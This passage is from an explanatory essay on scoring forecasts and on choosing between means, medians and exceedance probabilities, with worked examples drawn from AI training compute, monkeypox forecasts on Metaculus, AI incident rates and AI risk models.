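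Because g only has to preserve order, the scorer can measure errors in FLOP, in square roots of FLOP or in orders of magnitude, and the same percentile will still be the best forecast, just as percentiles carry over from one scale to another. But the choice of g can matter when the forecaster's distribution has such a thick tail that its mean is infinite. Every forecast then has an infinite expected error in FLOP, so the penalty can't separate good forecasts from bad ones. Using the logarithm for g usually solves this.

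The corresponding form for the mean is

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x),

where φ is any convex function and φ′ is its slope. The scorer can choose φ, but the difference y − x stays in the quantity's own units. If φ is minus the natural logarithm, the penalty becomes y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. A forecaster might assume that a penalty on ratios calls for a geometric mean, but her best forecast is still the ordinary mean, 1.4e30 FLOP.

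Some summaries have no consistent scoring function. Gneiting proved this for the average of the worst outcomes (such as the worst 5%), a popular measure of risk in finance, so nobody can rank forecasters on that number alone by averaging penalties.

### Converting the answer or the question

Suppose the organiser of a forecasting tournament wants answers as powers of ten. Kent Osband's revelation principle, from unpublished 1985 work that Gneiting builds on, shows how to adapt the penalty. If S(x, y) rewards reporting some summary, then converting the forecaster's answer back to the original units before scoring it rewards reporting the converted summary. With squared error, the organiser converts an answer of x to 10^x FLOP and squares the difference between this and the outcome in FLOP. The training-run forecaster should then answer 30.15, the base-10 logarithm of her mean.

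An organiser could also take the logarithm of the outcome but not of the answer. Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021) state this separately as the transformation principle in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts*, a paper on forecasting events such as earthquakes. Forecasters then answer on the log scale, and under squared error the best answer is the mean of the outcome's logarithm, 29.

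The instruction "give your expected value as a power of ten" therefore allows two answers that differ by a factor of 14, and the forecaster can't tell which to report unless she knows which calculation the organiser will do. If the organiser asks for a median and scores it with absolute error, she should answer 29 either way.

### When both forecasts are wrong

A consistent penalty guarantees that the right summary does best on average, but different consistent penalties can rank two wrong forecasts differently. Suppose the largest run turns out to be 1e28 FLOP, and two forecasters gave medians of 1e26 and 3e28. Their absolute errors in FLOP are 9.9e27 and 2e28, so the lower forecast scores better. Even a forecast of zero would score better than 3e28, because its error would be 1e28. On the log scale, the lower forecast is off by two orders of magnitude and the higher one by about half of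 one, so the higher forecast scores better.

The reversal also holds on average across possible outcomes. If outcomes follow the training-run distribution, the expected absolute error is 1.4e30 FLOP for a forecast of 1e27 and 5.2e30 FLOP for a forecast of 5e30, so the lower forecast is better. On the log scale, the higher forecast is better, with an expected error of 1.7 orders of magnitude compared with 2.0 for the lower one.

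*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) explains such reversals by breaking each penalty into thresholds. If the forecast is 3e28 FLOP and the outcome is 1e28, the forecast implies the wrong answer to "will the run exceed 2e28?" and to the same question about every other threshold between the two numbers. Every consistent penalty for a percentile is a weighted sum of the penalties for these wrong answers, and g determines how much each threshold counts. Absolute error in FLOP gives the same weight to every range that spans the same number of FLOP, so most of the weight is on very large thresholds. Absolute error on the log scale gives each order of magnitude the same weight.

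A forecaster with a lower average penalty at every threshold scores better on every scale. Ehm and colleagues check for this by plotting each forecaster's average penalty against the threshold, which they call a Murphy diagram. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which thresholds the reader cares about. For example, a score that depends mostly on thresholds near 1e30 FLOP is of little use to a regulator deciding whether to set a reporting limit at 1e27 FLOP.

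### Scoring whole distributions

The scorer has to choose a rule even when a forecaster publishes her whole distribution instead of a summary. Two common rules are the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the logarithmic score. Both are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty only by reporting the distribution she believes.

The CRPS extends absolute error to distributions. At each threshold t, the scorer takes F(t), the forecast probability of an outcome at or below t, and compares it with 1 if the outcome was at or below t and 0 if it was not. Squaring the differences and adding them up over all thresholds gives

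CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1(t ≥ y))² dt.

The sum can run over FLOP or over orders of magnitude, and this choice changes how much weight each threshold gets. The logarithmic score is simpler. It is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

For example, take again the second forecaster, whose lognormal has a median of 3e29 FLOP and a spread of half an order of magnitude, and suppose the outcome is 1.5e29 FLOP. In FLOP, the CRPS is 1.20e29 for the first forecaster and 1.28e29 for the second, so the first wins. On the log scale, the scores are 0.25 and 0.19 orders of magnitude, and the second wins. The logarithmic score puts the second ahead by 0.76 bits on both scales, because she gave the outcome 1.7 times as much density. (A lead of one bit means twice the density.)

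Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that the difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores stays the same under any smooth one-to-one change of scale. The change-of-variables factor at the outcome is the same for both forecasts, so it adds the same constant to both scores and cancels in the difference. Du also gave an example in which the CRPS lacks this property. For wind speeds between 11.5 and about 11.9, it gives a better score to one forecast when the scorer uses wind speed and to the other when the scorer uses wind power, which depends on the cube of speed.

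Du also favours the logarithmic score because it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The CRPS is best when the outcome is at the forecast's median, even if the forecaster gave that value almost no probability. Suppose the forecaster who is unsure whether a treaty will hold gives equal chances to runs near 1e27 and near 1e31 FLOP, and almost no chance to a run of 1e29. On the log scale, she would get a slightly better CRPS from a run of 1e29 than from a run of 1e27.

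The CRPS has practical advantages, however. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) points out that the logarithmic score needs a full distribution, while many forecasters publish only intervals. The weighted interval score, which is closely related to the CRPS, can be computed from a list of percentiles.

The logarithmic score also penalises overconfidence heavily. If the outcome were 1e27 FLOP, the second forecaster would fall behind the first by 13.8 bits, 18 times what she gained in the earlier example. A forecaster who gave the outcome no density would receive an infinite penalty. For a bell-shaped forecast, the logarithmic penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance to the outcome, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to that distance. Whether the heavier penalty is a flaw depends on the use. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues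 (2022) suggest in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* that a heavier penalty may suit forecasts of hospital beds, where too much caution is better than too much confidence.

They also give an example in favour of the CRPS. Two people forecast the number of goals in a football match, and both give 35% to the correct number, 2. One puts the rest of her probability close to 2, and the other spreads it much further away. Both get the same logarithmic score, but the first gets a better CRPS. A forecaster of training runs who just misses the right order of magnitude could reasonably want the same credit for being close, but she would have to accept that how close she was depends on the scale.

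### COVID-19 forecasts on two scales

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the choice of scale matters in practice. The researchers took forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, made one to four weeks ahead for 32 locations over 92 weeks. Each forecast consisted of 23 percentiles. They calculated the weighted interval score twice, first on the counts and then after adding one to each count and taking the logarithm.

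For a single forecast target, the models ranked in mostly the same order on the natural and log scales, but averaging over many targets changed their relative scores considerably. On the natural scale, large countries and epidemic peaks dominated the average, so a model scored much worse if it predicted further growth after a peak. On the log scale, missing the start of a wave, when numbers were still low, worsened its score more. One model improved on the log scale for cases because its overshoots were penalised less. The Hub's baseline model did worse because it often gave substantial probability to zero, which made its forecasts extremely wide in relative terms. The Hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales.

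The log scale also gave large and small targets nearly equal weight. On the natural scale, the score grew almost in proportion to the size of the forecast, with exponents between 0.83 and 0.89. On the log scale, the score hardly depended on size, although smaller targets scored slightly worse. The researchers had removed about 13% of observations as anomalies or negative counts, along with a few badly wrong forecasts. These exclusions were reasonable for showing the effect of the scale, but they make the rankings a poor guide to which model was best.

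The researchers' argument for the log scale applies to anything that grows exponentially. If two forecasts start from the same current value, their logarithms after t years differ by t times the difference in their growth rates. A five-year forecast of training compute that is wrong by a factor of ten therefore implies an annual growth multiplier that is off by a factor of about 1.6. If the true value is 1e29 FLOP, a forecast of 1e28 has an error of 9e28 FLOP and one of 1e30 has an error of 9e29. The natural scale penalises the high forecast ten times as much, even though both are equally wrong about growth.

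This method requires transforming the forecast and outcome before scoring them, because taking the logarithm of the finished score makes it improper. When Bosse and colleagues did this in a simulation where the true standard deviation was 1, a forecaster who reported 0.9 got the best score, so the rule rewarded overconfidence. The constant added to handle zeros before taking logarithms also affects how much each location counts. With a constant of 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest locations counted most. The researchers recommend using log-scale scores alongside natural-scale scores, since some decisions depend on absolute numbers.

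### Intervals and forecasting platforms

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, faced the same choice of scale while building an app that trains people to make forecasts. Users gave an interval they expected to contain the answer with a stated probability. The ends of a 90% interval can serve as the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the scorer can use the general form for percentiles and choose g. The penalty is then 5% of the interval's width, plus the distance from the answer to the nearer end if the answer falls outside the interval.

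Greenberg compared a linear version of this penalty with a logarithmic one. If the outcome is 1e27 FLOP, below the training-run forecaster's 90% interval of 2.3e27 to 4.4e30, the miss adds only 0.6% to the linear penalty, because the interval is so wide. On the log scale, the width adds 0.16 orders of magnitude to the penalty and the miss adds 0.36, so the miss triples it. As a rule of thumb, Greenberg recommends linear scoring for questions whose possible answers are similar in size, such as dates in the 20th century, and logarithmic scoring for positive quantities that span many orders of magnitude. The logarithmic version also gives the same score whether users answer in inches or miles.

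Neither version satisfied Greenberg for training, because both can produce unlimited losses and both give the same score whether the answer is in the middle of the interval or at its edge. He designed two new rules, "Distance" and "Order of magnitude", to have properties that his user tests suggested were desirable. He is willing to give up properness where it conflicts with ease of learning. That may suit a training app, but in a tournament it could give forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe.

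The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the logarithmic approach. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the score for a continuous question depends on the probability density the forecaster gave the outcome. If the outcome falls beyond either end of the question's range, the platform instead scores the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end, as it would for a yes-or-no question. By Du's result, the difference between two forecasters' scores on a question about training compute is the same whether the platform measures density per FLOP or per order of magnitude. Metaculus' limit on how sharp a distribution can be is an exception, because sharpness depends on the scale.

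Metaculus also calculates a Baseline score, which compares each forecast with one that treats all outcomes as equally likely, and what counts as "equally likely" depends on the scale. Suppose a question covers 1e26 to 1e32 FLOP. A forecast that is uniform in FLOP puts 90% of its probability above 1e31, while one that is uniform on the log scale puts a sixth in each order of magnitude. If the outcome is 1e29, the training-run forecaster beats the first by 7.4 bits and the second by 1.3. Her lead over another forecaster is the same with either baseline, but her lead over chance means little unless she knows which scale the platform used.

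## When does a forecast of incidents or harm need the mean?

A forecast of harm needs a mean when someone will add it to other forecasts or compare it with a cost. The mean of the total loss is the sum of the mean losses, even if the losses are related. Medians don't add up this way. Suppose an insurer covers 100 AI systems, each with a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss this year and a 90% chance of causing none. The median loss is zero for every system, so the medians add up to zero. The mean total is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of a year with no losses is about 1 in 38,000.

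The medians would also mislead anyone deciding whether to prevent the losses. A $5 million safeguard that prevents all of them saves $10 million on average, but every system's median loss is zero with or without it.

### Monkeypox forecasts on Metaculus

During the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, a blogger made this argument against Metaculus in *Metaculus and medians*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Metaculus had asked how many people worldwide would be infected that year, and 203 users had answered with probability distributions on a log scale. The platform combined these into one distribution and displayed its median, about 248,000 infections, as the "community prediction". The blogger wanted the expected number of infections and thought the median was far too low an estimate of it.

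The combined distribution gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million infections. That chance alone contributes at least 495,000 to the mean, or twice the median. (By Markov's inequality, the mean of a quantity that can't be negative is at least any threshold multiplied by the probability of reaching it.) The blogger calculated a mean of about 1.7 million, seven times the median, when ignoring everything above the 95th percentile, and 4.7 million, 19 times the median, when including values up to the 99th. For deaths, the median was 541 and the mean about 2,300.

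Nearly two-thirds of the 4.7 million came from the top 5% of the distribution, and the blogger doubted that forecasters had thought much about that part. Metaculus had asked each user for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, which determined the rest of the distribution. One possible entry, with quartiles of 743,000 and 15 million, had a mean nearly double the upper quartile.

The blogger conceded that medians protect a website from silly answers. If 4% of users forecast 100 times as much as everyone else, they raise the mean about fivefold. The blogger preferred to let users bet, as in a financial market, so that a forecaster with an extreme view could bet heavily on it and would lose heavily if it was wrong.

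One commenter pointed out that epidemics grow on a log scale. The square root of the world's population is about 90,000, so an outbreak that has infected that many people has gone through half the doublings it needs to infect everyone. This is a good reason to use the log scale when judging how much time is left to respond. But the expected number of infections still depends mostly on whether everyone gets infected, as the commenter agreed. The replies also included an example where a mean would be silly, a Metaculus question about when weakly general AI will become publicly known.

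The blogger accepted these points and suggested keeping percentiles for forecasts of AI arrival dates but giving a mean for forecasts of infections. Alternatively, Metaculus could show both on every log-scale question and let readers ignore whichever made no sense. When someone asked how to score forecasts of the mean, the blogger suggested a rule that is proper on the natural scale, as squared error is, but doubted that anyone could extract an expected value from a confidence interval spanning orders of magnitude.

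The infections question, Gaia and Tamay's (2022) *How many human infections of monkeypox will be estimated to have occurred*, never got a numerical answer because Metaculus resolved it as "Ambiguous" in February 2025. The final median forecast was 104,000. Metaculus' *What will be the worldwide number of confirmed monkeypox (mpox) infections*, a related series of yearly questions, gives 83,800 for what appears to be 2022. That figure counts only confirmed infections, so the true number was higher.

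The final forecasts support the blogger's doubts about the tail. According to Metaculus' page for the infections question, the combined forecast still gave a 0.3% chance of more than 500 million infections when the question closed on the last day of 2022. Hardly any forecaster can have believed that by then, yet the tail adds at least 1.5 million to the mean, or 14 times the median. Metaculus' *How many deaths due to monkeypox will be estimated to have occurred* (2022) closed with a median of 272 and a 0.1% chance of more than 5 million deaths, which adds at least 5,000 to the mean. If Metaculus had displayed means, they would have depended more on the shape of its distributions than on its users' views.

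The median of 248,000 was probably closer to the truth than the mean of 4.7 million, but an outcome of around 100,000 is no evidence against the mean, because the forecast gave a 50% chance of an outcome below the median. Testing the mean would take many comparable forecasts. It would take 45 independent ones to have a 90% chance of seeing even one outcome in the top 5%.

Medians were also unstable during the outbreak. Swift Centre's *Monkeypox outlook* (2022) reports that its panel's median forecast for worldwide cases in 2022 rose from about 45,000 at the end of June to 392,500 in early August. Anyone who had planned for 45,000 cases would have needed to revise the plan within six weeks, even though the new median was inside the panel's June 80% interval of 13,500 to 525,000.

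### A 40% chance that everyone dies

In the same thread, the blogger gave a more extreme example. Suppose Metaculus users thought there was a 40% chance that unaligned AI would kill everyone and a 60% chance that it would kill one person. The blogger imagined Metaculus reporting this as a prediction of 9,200 deaths, which would help nobody.

However, Metaculus reports medians, and 9,200 is close to the geometric mean instead, since 8 billion raised to the power 0.4 is about 9,100. The median is one death, because that outcome has a 60% probability. This strengthens the blogger's case, because one death is an even worse summary than 9,200.

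The mean is 3.2 billion deaths, which nobody in the example expects either, but it is still useful for comparing policies. Reducing the chance that everyone dies from 40% to 39% lowers the mean by 80 million deaths and leaves the median at one. When the probabilities are nearly equal, a small change in them can also move the median a lot. If the chance that everyone dies rises from 49% to 51%, the median jumps from one death to 8 billion, while the mean rises only from 3.9 billion to 4.1 billion. Readers who just want to know what the forecasters believe learn more from the 40% than from any of these averages.

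### An uncertain incident rate

A forecast of rare incidents can give an expected number or a probability, which are calculated differently. Suppose a forecaster is unsure how often a certain kind of serious AI incident happens. Her distribution for the rate is lognormal, with a median of 0.01 incidents a year, or one a century, and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. For simplicity, she assumes that the rate is constant and that one incident doesn't make another more likely.

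With this spread, the mean rate is 14 times the median, or 0.14 a year, so she expects 1.4 incidents over ten years. The median rate would give 0.1.

The chance of at least one incident needs more care. If she knew the rate, λ, the number of incidents in T years would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The chance of no incidents would be exp(−λT). Since she doesn't know the rate, she has to calculate this chance for every possible rate and average the results:

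P(at least one incident) = 1 − E[exp(−λT)]

Here E is the probability-weighted average over her distribution for λ. The answer has no simple formula for a lognormal, but a numerical calculation gives about 25%.

| Method | Expected incidents in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Use the median rate | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Use the mean rate | 1.4 | 76% |
| Average over all possible rates | 1.4 | 25% |

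The shortcuts fail because the chance of an incident doesn't rise in proportion to the rate. Over ten years, that chance is 1% at a rate of 0.001 a year, 9.5% at 0.01, 63% at 0.1 and almost 100% at 1. Raising the rate from 1 to 10 a year multiplies the expected number of incidents by ten but barely changes the chance of having one. High rates therefore raise the mean rate much more than the chance of an incident, so using the mean rate gives 76%, which is too high. This shortcut is always too high when the rate is uncertain, by Jensen's inequality, because the graph of 1 − exp(−λT) curves downwards.

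The 9.5% is the correct median chance of an incident, because that chance always rises with the rate. But a forecaster who is unsure which chance is right should state the average of the possible chances, and the high rates in her distribution raise this average well above the median. The median can also be too high. If her median rate were 1 a year, with the same spread, the median chance would be 99.995%, but the average would be about 87%.

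No single rate gives both the correct chance of an incident and the correct expected number of incidents. A known rate of 0.029 a year would give the correct 25% chance, but only 0.29 expected incidents instead of the forecaster's 1.4. The forecaster gives a 75% chance of no incidents and a 2.5% chance of ten or more, and the cases with ten or more contribute most of the 1.4.

### The case against the mean

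Three-quarters of the expected incidents come from the top 5% of the forecaster's distribution, where the rate is above 0.44 a year. Half come from the top 1%, where it is above two a year. She probably chose a standard deviation of one order of magnitude to express her uncertainty about rates near one a century, not because she had evidence about rates 200 times higher.

New evidence can also change the mean a lot. If ten years pass without an incident, which she considers the most likely result, she can rule out most of the high rates, and her expected number of incidents for the following ten years falls from 1.4 to 0.16. This makes her mean a weak basis for a long-term budget.

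For the severity of incidents, the mean may not even be finite. Suppose the cost of an incident follows a power law, so that the chance of a cost above s is

P(cost > s) = (s/m)^(−α),

where m is the smallest possible cost and α determines how quickly the tail thins out. With α at 1, a cost ten times as large is a tenth as likely to be exceeded. Each further order of magnitude then adds the same amount to the mean, so the mean grows without limit. It is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, and otherwise it is mα/(α − 1).

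If the minimum cost is $1 million and α is 1.2, the median cost is $1.8 million and the mean is $6 million. If α is 0.8, the median is only slightly higher, at $2.4 million, but the mean is infinite. Two forecasters could therefore agree closely about the cost of a typical incident but disagree about whether the expected cost is finite.

Real incidents have finite costs, so a forecaster can cap the possible cost, but the cap then largely determines the mean. With α at 0.8, counting every cost above $1 billion as $1 billion gives a mean of $16 million. A cap of $1 trillion gives $75 million, and a cap of $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, gives $195 million.

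A forecast of an arrival date has no mean if the event may never happen. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that AI will never reach some level of capability can't average "never" with a list of years. She still has a median date, because she thinks arrival is more likely than not. She could publish the mean date assuming AI does reach that level, but this would make arrival look closer than she believes it is. The median under the same assumption would be only the 40th percentile of her full forecast.

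### Exceedance probabilities and caps

Exceedance probabilities avoid most of these problems. Suppose the forecaster with the uncertain incident rate decides that rates above one a year are impossible and replaces them with one a year. Her expected number of incidents over ten years falls from 1.4 to 0.77, but the chance of at least one stays at 25%, because a rate of one a year makes an incident almost certain within ten years. For the arrival date, she can give the probability of arrival by 2030, by 2040 and by 2060, even if arrival may never happen.

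They don't remove uncertainty about the tail. In the power-law example, the chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion is 0.4% if α is 0.8 and 0.025% if α is 1.2. That is a 16-fold difference, but a decision-maker can work with it more easily than with a mean that could be either $6 million or infinite.

Laws often use thresholds too. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risks as those that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company that wants to know how likely its model is to cause such an event needs an exceedance probability, not an expected loss.

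Insurers and people who set public budgets still need expected losses, which a single exceedance probability can't replace. A 1% chance of losing more than $1 billion could mean an expected loss of little more than $10 million or of many billions, depending on what happens above the threshold. A forecaster who has to give a mean can state the cap she used and recalculate the mean with a thinner and a thicker tail. The monkeypox post similarly gave one mean that stopped at the 95th percentile and another that stopped at the 99th. By comparing the two, a planner can see that the result depends on outcomes that almost nobody had considered.

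### How AI risk models summarise losses

Several recent AI risk models report expected losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI paper, multiplies how often a harmful sequence of events begins, how likely it is to be completed and how much harm results. For each input, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The researchers fit a distribution to these answers and combine the inputs by drawing thousands of random samples.

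For inputs with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they use the PERT distribution, which has a minimum a, a maximum b and a mode m. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. The maximum guarantees a finite mean but also rules out any larger value. If the mode is 1, the minimum 0.1 and the maximum 1,000, the mean is 167, and doubling the maximum almost doubles the mean. When an input spans several orders of magnitude, the expected loss therefore depends mainly on the maximum of the fitted distribution, which readers can't see from the final figure.

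Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine human experts estimated the inputs for one type, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and language models simulating experts estimated the inputs for the other eight. In the human experts' results, the mean loss was above the 75th percentile, so there was a more than 75% chance that the loss would be smaller than the "expected" one.

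The study also shows that a mean can change when only the stated uncertainty changes. For espionage by the most capable attackers and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected loss was lower when attackers used current AI than when they didn't. One reason was that the language models' estimates reflected the possibility that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. The other was that these estimates often had narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline without AI. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. A reader who saw only the means might conclude that AI made these attacks less harmful, when part of the drop came from how the estimators expressed their uncertainty.

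The methodology paper says that such models can support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". Because the samples reflect uncertainty about the inputs but leave out the variation in losses from year to year, X is the probability that the expected annual loss is above $Y, not the probability that the actual loss is. In the incident-rate example, the forecaster gives a 16% chance that the expected number of incidents over ten years is above one, but a 25% chance that at least one incident happens.

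Murray and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They note that the damage from each attack probably has a fat tail, that experts find it hard to estimate extreme events intuitively, and that modelling the tail separately would probably improve accuracy. They also say that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount to the expected harm. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

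Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to compare the safety thresholds of different AI companies. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which the researchers treat as a lower bound. They calculate that if a model can carry out a complete network attack, keeping the expected additional harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting the model's effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

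That 1.5% depends heavily on the baseline estimate. If harm rises in proportion to the baseline, as the model assumes, the same calculation gives 7.5% for a baseline of $100 billion and 0.75% for $1 trillion. The other inputs are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions. Anterola and colleagues therefore rely on a weaker conclusion, that public access to such a model would exceed the $1 billion benchmark even at the low end of the interval. They also point out that the benchmark doesn't quite fit, because the California law refers to a single incident and their figure is a yearly total, so thousands of small frauds could add up to $1 billion without any of them being a catastrophe.

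They don't publish a figure for biological risk because they consider the evidence too thin, but Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, propose a biosecurity score for AI models, intended to be comparable to expected casualties per incident. A score like this can be the same for many incidents with a few casualties each as for a small chance of a pandemic, even though the two would call for very different precautions.

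### What incident databases can support

Public records of AI incidents can't yet provide the rates that such models need. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI and how often that use causes harm. An increase in any of these could make the count rise.

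The main databases depend heavily on news coverage. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, notes that the media favour surprising or controversial events, that only a very small fraction of the incidents they report reach the database, and that almost all of the reports are in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 46.9% of the incidents in a second database, AIAAIC, in the United States and 5.9% in China. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies tell their investors, reports that such databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries.

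These biases also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes two that work in opposite directions. Growing public attention increases reporting just as more people start using AI, which makes use and incidents appear more closely linked than they are. Meanwhile, journalists lose interest in incidents that have become routine. According to the paper, underreporting is probably by far the larger effect, so a fall in the reported incident rate could partly reflect this loss of interest.

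If a forecaster is unsure what share of incidents people report, dividing the reported count by her average estimate of that share underestimates the mean number of incidents. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, and she thinks it equally likely that people report 1% or 50% of all incidents. The true number is either 10,000 or 200, so the mean is 5,100. Dividing 100 by the average share, 25.5%, gives only 392. The 1% case accounts for most of the mean, and it is also the case in which she can learn least from the database.

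A database gives a lower bound on the number of incidents if its entries are genuine, and it can show a trend if reporting habits stay stable. Mengesha and colleagues build their method on these two uses. They estimate harm and exposure in two periods, treat each estimate as lognormal around a median, and calculate the probability that harm is growing faster than exposure. The method gives no estimate if experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

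Medians are reasonable for this purpose because the method compares one period with another. If the uncertainty is equally wide in both periods, the ratio of the mean to the median stays the same, so both grow at the same rate. If the uncertainty widens, the mean grows faster than the median. For example, widening the 95% interval from a factor of 3 either way to a factor of 10 raises the mean by 70% even if the median is unchanged. An analyst who wants the trend in expected harm would have to include that rise, although it may reflect only poorer data.

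In their case study of chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, the recorded harm is distributed unevenly. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, with a harm count of two. For 2025 they found 12 entries, six times as many, but the harm count was between 10,014 and 110,025, at least 5,000 times as high. Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people, so nearly all of the count came from the other six, which were safety tests and reports covering many users. The median entry in 2025 is therefore almost useless for estimating the total, which depends on how the analysts turned a few broad reports into numbers.

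*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act requires companies whose AI systems pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities, which could give investigators much fuller information than the public databases have. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish these reports, and that California's rules cover only a handful of developers and the most severe events. Outside forecasters will therefore still have to estimate how many incidents never reach the news, and that estimate can easily span an order of magnitude.

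## Do middle values of the inputs give the middle value of the forecast?

The medians of the inputs give the median of the forecast only in special cases. If a forecast depends on one uncertain input and always rises with it, the input's median gives the forecast's median, because the values stay in the same order. But forecasts of training compute combine several uncertain inputs, such as spending, hardware prices and the efficiency of algorithms, and the medians of these may not give the median forecast. That depends on whether the model adds or multiplies the inputs, on the shapes of their distributions and on whether they move together.

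### Adding and multiplying

Two independent quantities, each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, form nine equally likely pairs. The products of these pairs are 1, 10, 10, 100, 100, 100, 1,000, 1,000 and 10,000, so the median product is 100, which equals the product of the two medians. The sums are 2, 11, 11, 20, 101, 101, 110, 110 and 200, so the median sum is 101, about five times the sum of the two medians. The median sum is this high because five of the nine pairs contain at least one 100, and a single 100 makes the sum at least 101.

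| Summary | Each quantity | Sum of the two summaries | True value for the sum | Product of the two summaries | True value for the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 20 | 101 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 37 | 74 | 74 | 1,369 | 1,369 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 20 | 37 | 100 | 100 |

The mean of a product equals the product of the means only if the quantities are uncorrelated. If the two quantities always take the same value, the mean of their sum is still 74, but the mean of their product rises from 1,369 to 3,367. The median of the sum falls to 20, because each percentile of the sum is now the sum of the inputs' values at that percentile.

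The training-run forecast has the same problem. If two companies' largest runs each follow that distribution independently, their medians add up to 2e29 FLOP. But the larger of the two runs has a median of 3.5e29 FLOP, so the median of the total must be higher still.

### When medians multiply

If two independent quantities are each symmetrical on the log scale, their product is too, and its centre on that scale is the sum of their centres. In ordinary units, this means you can multiply their medians to get the median of the product. Independent lognormals meet this condition, and so do the values 1, 10 and 100, which are equally spaced on the log scale.

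When distributions are lopsided, multiplying the medians may not give the median of the product. Suppose two independent quantities each have a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 100. Both medians are 1, but the median of the product is 100, because there is only a 36% chance that both quantities are 1. Multiplying the geometric means still gives the geometric mean of the product, because means of logarithms always add. Each quantity has a geometric mean of 6.3, and the product has a geometric mean of 40, which is neither its median nor a value it can take.

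### Why extremes do not multiply

Suppose two independent lognormal factors each have the same spread as the training-run forecast, so each 90% interval extends 1.64 orders of magnitude (a factor of 44) either side of the median. Multiplying the two upper ends together, and the two lower ends together, gives an interval for the product that extends 3.29 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,950) either side. The product's correct 90% interval extends 2.33 orders of magnitude (a factor of 212) either side.

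The correct interval is narrower than the one obtained by multiplying the factors' extremes, because independent errors partly cancel. The variances of the factors' logarithms add, so if two factors each have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, their product has a standard deviation of √2 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the extremes of their 90% intervals gives a range of 3.29 orders of magnitude either way, which holds 98% of the probability. With three equal factors, the chance of exceeding the product of their 95th percentiles is about 0.2%, and with six it is about 3 in 100,000. Multiplying the extremes gives the right interval only if the factors are perfectly correlated.

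### Simulating the arrival of transformative AI

Modellers usually avoid these shortcuts by simulating. Epoch AI did so in its Direct Approach model, which forecasts when enough compute will be available to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. Each run of the simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a value for every input from its distribution.
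2. Project three quantities year by year, namely spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar and the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed.
3. Multiply the three to get "effective" FLOP.
4. Find the first year in which effective FLOP exceeds the amount that transformative AI requires, which is also uncertain.

The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of runs in which arrival has happened by then. The median arrival year is 2029, the 10th percentile is 2025 and the 90th is 2084. In 9% of runs, compute is still insufficient in 2100, so the model gives no mean date.

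The multiplication in step 3 is simple, but the quantities being multiplied aren't lognormal. Spending can't exceed a maximum share of world output. The 80% interval for that share is 0.0137% to 1.46%, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the model's figure for world output in 2023. Algorithmic progress also has a limit, which is a lognormal number of orders of magnitude with a median of about five. Because that number is an exponent, the mean of the resulting factor is infinite. Epoch AI reports percentiles, which are still finite.

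The compute requirement comes partly from a scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of training removes. Epoch AI gave α and β normal distributions centred on 0.34 and 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a developer divides compute optimally between size and data, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 90 times as much compute at the central values. If both exponents are one standard deviation lower, it takes about 220 times as much, and if both are one standard deviation higher, about 48 times. Symmetrical inputs therefore give an output that is skewed even on a log scale.

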